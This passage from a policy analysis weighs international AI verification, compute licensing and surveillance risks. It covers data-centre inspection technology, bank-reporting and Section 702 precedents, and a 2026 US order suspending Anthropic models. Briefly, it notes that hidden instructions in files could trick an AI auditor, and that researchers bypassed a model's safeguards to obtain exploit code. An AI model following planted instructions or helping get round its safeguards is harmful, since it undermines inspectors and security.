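### How close the technology is

The most optimistic estimate comes from the University of Oxford's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which finds that governments could verify compliance with AI rules in data centres "within a few years if serious efforts are made". One scheme it describes needs special checking hardware in each data centre and a separate facility, verified by both sides, for the confidential computations. Cankaya would prefer to put a sealed room in every data centre, so that secrets never leave the building even in encrypted form, but concedes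 that more rooms mean more places where something could leak. Baker and colleagues give no date, and think cheats will probably be able to get around both the chip features and the external devices until researchers have made substantial progress.

The tests so far cover parts of the problem. Lawfare describes a demonstration by OpenMined, a nonprofit, with the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The participants inspected the same code, then ran it on private data from several organisations without revealing the data to each other. The demonstration worked, but the organisations wanted it to, and an inspection between rivals would be much harder. A separate prototype uses an AI auditor that reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer reveals at most two bits of information, but an inspector could learn a lot by asking many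 questions, and hidden instructions in the files might trick the auditor.

Other parts exist only on paper. Cankaya knows of no finished fixed-circuit device that would scrub hidden signals from network traffic, and leaves open how to install the taps securely or even power them. The working paper's target is equipment that costs less than a tenth, and ideally a hundredth, as much as the hardware it monitors, but nobody has built a complete system and tried to break it. In 2026, IFP, an American think tank, was still recommending that the government and industry create test sites, prize competitions and a fully verifiable data centre.

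The sealed room may be ready sooner than the taps. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says that developers can already use proven technology, including one-way data links, to build data centres that protect AI models from hostile states. These data centres only have to keep outsiders away from their owners' secrets, but an inspection room would also have to contain computers that belong to the outsiders.

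Zero-knowledge proofs might one day make the room unnecessary. They let an operator prove mathematically that a certain model produced a certain answer, without showing the inspector the question, the answer or the weights. One system needed 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The pass should take about half a second to run. At that rate, 3,000 proofs a day would need only 28 of those chips, though larger models and longer conversations would need more. Existing methods also usually reveal the model's design, and they work with whole numbers, so their results do not exactly match those of real AI chips.

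Plan A's deal would begin in 2028 or 2029. If a serious effort to develop privacy-preserving methods started in 2027 and took three years, they would arrive in 2030, after the inspectors. Ordinary network taps are already on sale, and about a hundred American service providers use one company's version to carry out lawful wiretaps. A deal signed on schedule might therefore have to start with taps that can produce readable copies, and later add the devices that limit them to hashes.

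## Whether the powers would be used for other purposes

If Plan A began with taps that can produce readable copies, officials would at first use them to look for forbidden training. Critics expect later officials to find other uses. Two American systems have run long enough to test that expectation: the reports banks make about their customers, and the surveillance of foreigners under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. More direct evidence of how officials use discretion over AI comes from June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export law against an AI model already on public sale.

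### What happened to bank reporting

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required American banks to report large cash transactions, and the Treasury set the threshold at $10,000. Congress was mainly worried about criminals and tax evaders who hid money in secret foreign accounts. Starting in the 1990s, banks also had to report transactions that looked suspicious, without telling the customer. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress required identity checks for new accounts, made fighting terrorism one of the law's purposes, and extended the rules to more kinds of business, such as stockbrokers.

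Inflation also widened the cash rule without anyone changing it. The threshold is still $10,000, but that sum bought in 1970 what roughly $80,000 buys now, so the rule covers many transactions that its drafters would have considered too small. In the 2023 fiscal year, the Treasury's financial crimes office received about 20.8 million cash reports and 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity.

Nobody knows how much crime this prevents. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated in a 2020 report that 72% of law-enforcement staff at six agencies had used bank reports in their investigations. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, found in 2018 that 4% of suspicious-activity reports led to a follow-up inquiry at the median bank it surveyed. Both findings can be true, because investigators may value a database even if they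 never look at most of its entries.

A bank risks a heavy penalty for missing a criminal and almost nothing for reporting an innocent customer, so it reports too many customers. Cloud providers required to check their customers against a vague list of warning signs would have the same incentive. But nearly everyone needs a bank account, while only a few companies rent 40,000 chips, so a compute rule with a high threshold might produce dozens of reports a year instead of millions. The number would grow as training runs got larger, much as inflation brought more transactions under the cash rule, and it would grow faster if regulators lowered the threshold.

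When companies know who their customers are, a government can use that knowledge for control, as Canada did in February 2022. It invoked emergency powers against a truckers' protest that had blocked central Ottawa, and banks froze more than 200 accounts without a court order. The banks could act within days because they had already identified their customers. In 2024, long after the banks had released the money, a federal judge ruled that invoking the powers had been unreasonable. A government could order a cloud provider to cut off selected customers just as quickly.

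### Section 702 and the data-centre operator

Since 2008, Section 702 has let the US government compel American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general procedures, usually once a year, but not each target. The data also includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and FBI agents can search it for an American's name even though it was collected to watch foreigners. An opinion the court released in 2023 described searches that broke the FBI's rules, including some for people arrested in the 2020 racial-justice protests and a batch covering 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

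The law also came to cover more companies. One company refused an order, and in 2022 the court agreed that it was not the kind of service provider the law covered. The New York Times later reported that the dispute was about a data centre. In April 2024 Congress widened the definition to include other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. Civil-liberties groups objected that the new wording could cover a landlord or a repair firm. The Justice Department promised to apply the new definition only to the type of company in the court case, but this promise does not bind a later attorney general.

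Data-centre operators are also the businesses that a compute licence would register. Officials who wanted to use Section 702 more widely would then have a list of businesses to approach and, if the licence required readable taps, the equipment for collecting the data. The comparison is much weaker for a register that only lists chips, because Section 702 exists to collect what people write and the register would hold none of it.

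### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's report of the text, carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic needed an individual licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. This applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

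Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had described only one narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and only verbally. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

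The administration saw the events differently. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious bypass and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. But a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

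Four members of the House, two from each party, tried to find out which account was right. In a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether officials had tested rival models against the same standard, what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted, and who would decide. A company applying for an ordinary licence would expect to know most of this in advance.

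Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American institutions on an approved list. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. The company also promised government testers computing power for their work and earlier access to its most capable models. The dispute had been about one bypass, but Lutnick's final letter, quoted in Alberto's *Fable is Back*, extends Anthropic's commitments to future models and lets the department reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change".

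### Two readings of the same events

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result licensing in all but name in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). It cites the order and what OpenAI did next. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, then launched it widely only after the administration agreed. Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). The Center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but it worries that a president could secretly give one political party's national committee early access to a new model and refuse the other's, or hold back a company that competes with one his family had invested in.

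The government rejects this description. Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele* reports that a White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases and that testing is voluntary. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order at a House hearing in July reported by S&P Global (2026). He said it rested on the department's own assessment of the risk and that such letters do not need the review by other departments that licence applications get. He also said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

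Kessler's last remark makes it hard to accept that the system is voluntary. Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6 all had to wait for officials' permission, so they were in effect licensed for part of that summer. The rules for later models are unclear. In August the administration finished its framework for testing them, but it had still not published the framework as of 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

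Officials were also fairly clearly using an old power for a new purpose, and their legal basis was a stretch. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence users from certain countries, then applied it to all foreigners. Export law has traditionally not covered cloud services, just as it did not cover rented chips, and Fable's users never receive the model. Commerce could answer that rivals can still copy the model's abilities by distillation. But the same regulations do not treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct much of its source code. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says Commerce had regularly used private letters of this type to restrict sales of chips and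 chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but never this broadly.

It is much less clear whether the government also used its power to punish an opponent. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Ten days before that order, when President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary testing, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute had warned that such powers could become a weapon against companies in conflict with the administration, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Other facts suggest the order was not a punishment. Amazon's warning was about Fable, OpenAI faced limits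 too, and the affair ended in less than three weeks. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell a sound decision from a vindictive one. Even the negotiations seem to have depended on personalities. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a hands-off role, which helped to reduce friction.

The order also shows how control can lead to surveillance, even without wiretaps or inspectors. Anthropic had to shut out Americans because it did not know who they were. A company that feared another such order could protect its business by asking every user for a passport. Anthropic had already begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards.

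Chips would be easier to control selectively. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only at physical chokepoints, where officials can track goods by serial number. An official with a chip register could refuse one company's next order without affecting other companies' customers. That would spare the public an outage like the one in June, but it would also let an official punish a company with less public attention. The refusal would take longer to harm the company, because it would keep the chips it already had.

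### What officials can already do

Supporters of Plan A can cite the Anthropic affair as evidence for their side. The AI Futures Project had answered Krier by pointing to powers the president already has. One of these was blocking a model with export controls, which the administration did in June 2026, though a court could still rule that it lacked the authority.

The project overstates the president's power when it claims that he can take over a company under the Defense Production Act. The act lets the president put defence orders ahead of other customers' and demand information from industry, which is how the Biden administration could require reports on large training runs. Congress let the act's original power to requisition property lapse in 1953, a year after the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills. A president could still do an AI company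 a lot of damage without taking it over, by putting the Pentagon ahead of other customers for its computing power.

Officials can also obtain people's conversations with chatbots, though the rules depend on the type of record they want. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that customers have no Fourth Amendment claim to their bank's records about them, because they gave the bank the information voluntarily. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court declined to extend this to a week or more of a phone's location history, because it reveals too much about a person's life and nobody really chooses to share it. A federal appeals court had already required a warrant for the contents of emails in 2010, and large providers generally insist on one. Courts would probably treat a conversation about an illness more like an email than a bank statement. A cloud provider's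 records of who rents its chips seem much more like Miller's bank records, so officials could often get them with a subpoena.

AI companies can already see users' conversations without compute licensing. Before the February 2026 shooting in Canada, according to an account quoted in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, OpenAI banned the killer's account but did not tell the police, because its leaders decided that the posts did not show a credible or imminent threat. After the shooting, Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI's executives to discuss when companies should tell the police. Pressure to report more to the police can therefore come from a horrified public as well as from ambitious officials, and it will probably increase after each such case, with or without compute licensing.

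A licence would add more to some powers than to others. The table compares current American law with a licence for large clusters inside the United States.

| Power | Now | With a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Learn who owns large clusters | By asking companies one at a time | From a permanent register |
| Withdraw a model from the public | Used in June 2026, on disputed authority | Clearer authority, if the licence covers inference |
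| Stop a domestic training run | No clear power | Refusal before the run starts |
| Refuse a domestic company new chips | No general power | Yes, for each purchase above the threshold |
| Read conversations | Warrants, foreign-intelligence orders, and whatever companies report | Nothing more, unless the licence requires stored chats or readable taps |

The AI Futures Project is therefore right that much of the danger already exists, but most of that danger concerns finished models. Licensing would give officials new power over companies at an earlier stage. If officials refused a licence, the public would have no product to miss and might never hear of the refusal.

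### The same records in Europe and China

European law still treats information as private when a company holds it. The EU's data protection rules require each holder to state a purpose for the data and generally forbid using it for a new purpose incompatible with that one. Since 2014 the EU's highest court has repeatedly ruled against laws that made telephone companies keep everybody's records for possible police use. In 2022 it also struck down a rule that opened registers of company owners to the general public, because curiosity did not justify exposing the people listed. A European chip register would have to meet similar tests, although governments have more freedom when they can show a serious threat to national security.

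China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Other laws require companies to help the security services, and no independent court is likely to side with a company that refuses. A readable tap would therefore add less to the Chinese government's legal powers than to the American government's, though it would still let officials get information without asking companies for it. Plan A's effect on liberty could therefore differ greatly between the two countries, even though it would put much the same equipment in both.

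### Which safeguards have worked

Not collecting the data is the safeguard with the best record. In 2016 a federal grand jury demanded a user's records from Signal, an encrypted messaging service, which could supply only the dates when the account was created and last used. In 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, but OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers under zero-data-retention agreements. A register that holds no information about users and a tap that physically cannot send out readable text would have the same advantage.

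Limits on what the powers can be used for are less reliable, because they last only as long as governments respect them. German law forbids the police to use data from the motorway lorry toll system, even to investigate a murder, and the ban has survived repeated calls to relax it. American tax records had strong legal protection for almost fifty years after the Watergate scandal, but in 2025 the tax agency agreed to help immigration officers find people's addresses. A judge ordered a halt that November, after the agency had handed over thousands of addresses.

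Requiring approval for each search can help, even without a warrant. By the official estimate, FBI searches for Americans in Section 702 data fell from as many as 3.4 million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023, after the bureau tightened its rules. Part of the drop has other causes, because one investigation into foreign hackers accounted for more than half of the 2021 total and the counting method changed. A proposal to require warrants for such searches failed in the House in April 2024 on a 212-212 tie. A sensible equivalent for compute would let inspectors check chips and meters freely but require a judge's approval before they open any user's conversation.

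Auditors are good at discovering abuse if the government cannot remove them. Much of what the public knows about improper searches comes from the surveillance court and official reviews. But the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the independent agency that reviews counter-terrorism surveillance, lost its quorum in January 2025 when President Trump removed its three Democratic members. An auditor of compute licences would need more protection from removal, perhaps by reporting to Congress or by including members whom other countries appoint.

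An expiry date helps when a programme has produced few results. Congress let the National Security Agency's power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk from companies expire in March 2020. The latest version of the programme had cost about $100 million and produced very few useful leads. But Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and the 2024 renewal also widened the definition of a service provider. It would be hard to judge whether a compute licence was working, because its defenders could always say that no catastrophe had happened yet. An expiry date would at least force them to argue for the licence in public.

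Appeals matter most for the control argument, but their usual weakness is delay. A customer sued over the Fable order on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later and no court appears to have ruled on whether they were lawful. Export control law also exempts most of the Commerce Department's decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging a federal agency. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, judicial review and a way for Congress to overrule restrictions on a model. Another option is to put the burden of acting on the government, as American merger law does. Large companies notify the government of a planned merger and usually wait 30 days, after which they may go ahead unless officials ask for more information or go to court. A compute licence could work this way, but a dangerous training run could then proceed if an overworked office missed its deadline.

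Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, described in King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), would let the government inspect AI models but not block their release. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to their most capable models at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 a day. Officials could warn the public about a model, but they could not demand favours in exchange for permission to release it. People who fear irreversible harm will find this too weak, because a company could release a model despite a warning.

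Shared control has worked where no single government had power over the system. In 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses, to revoke Russia's national domains, and ICANN refused. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between the world's banks, had owners in many countries, but it kept a copy of its data in the United States. After September 2001 it secretly gave the US Treasury access to that data under American subpoenas. Plan A's data centres would also be in the territory of the government best placed to misuse them. A foreign keyholder could protect the data centres' users from that government only if the taps could not produce readable text without the foreign key.
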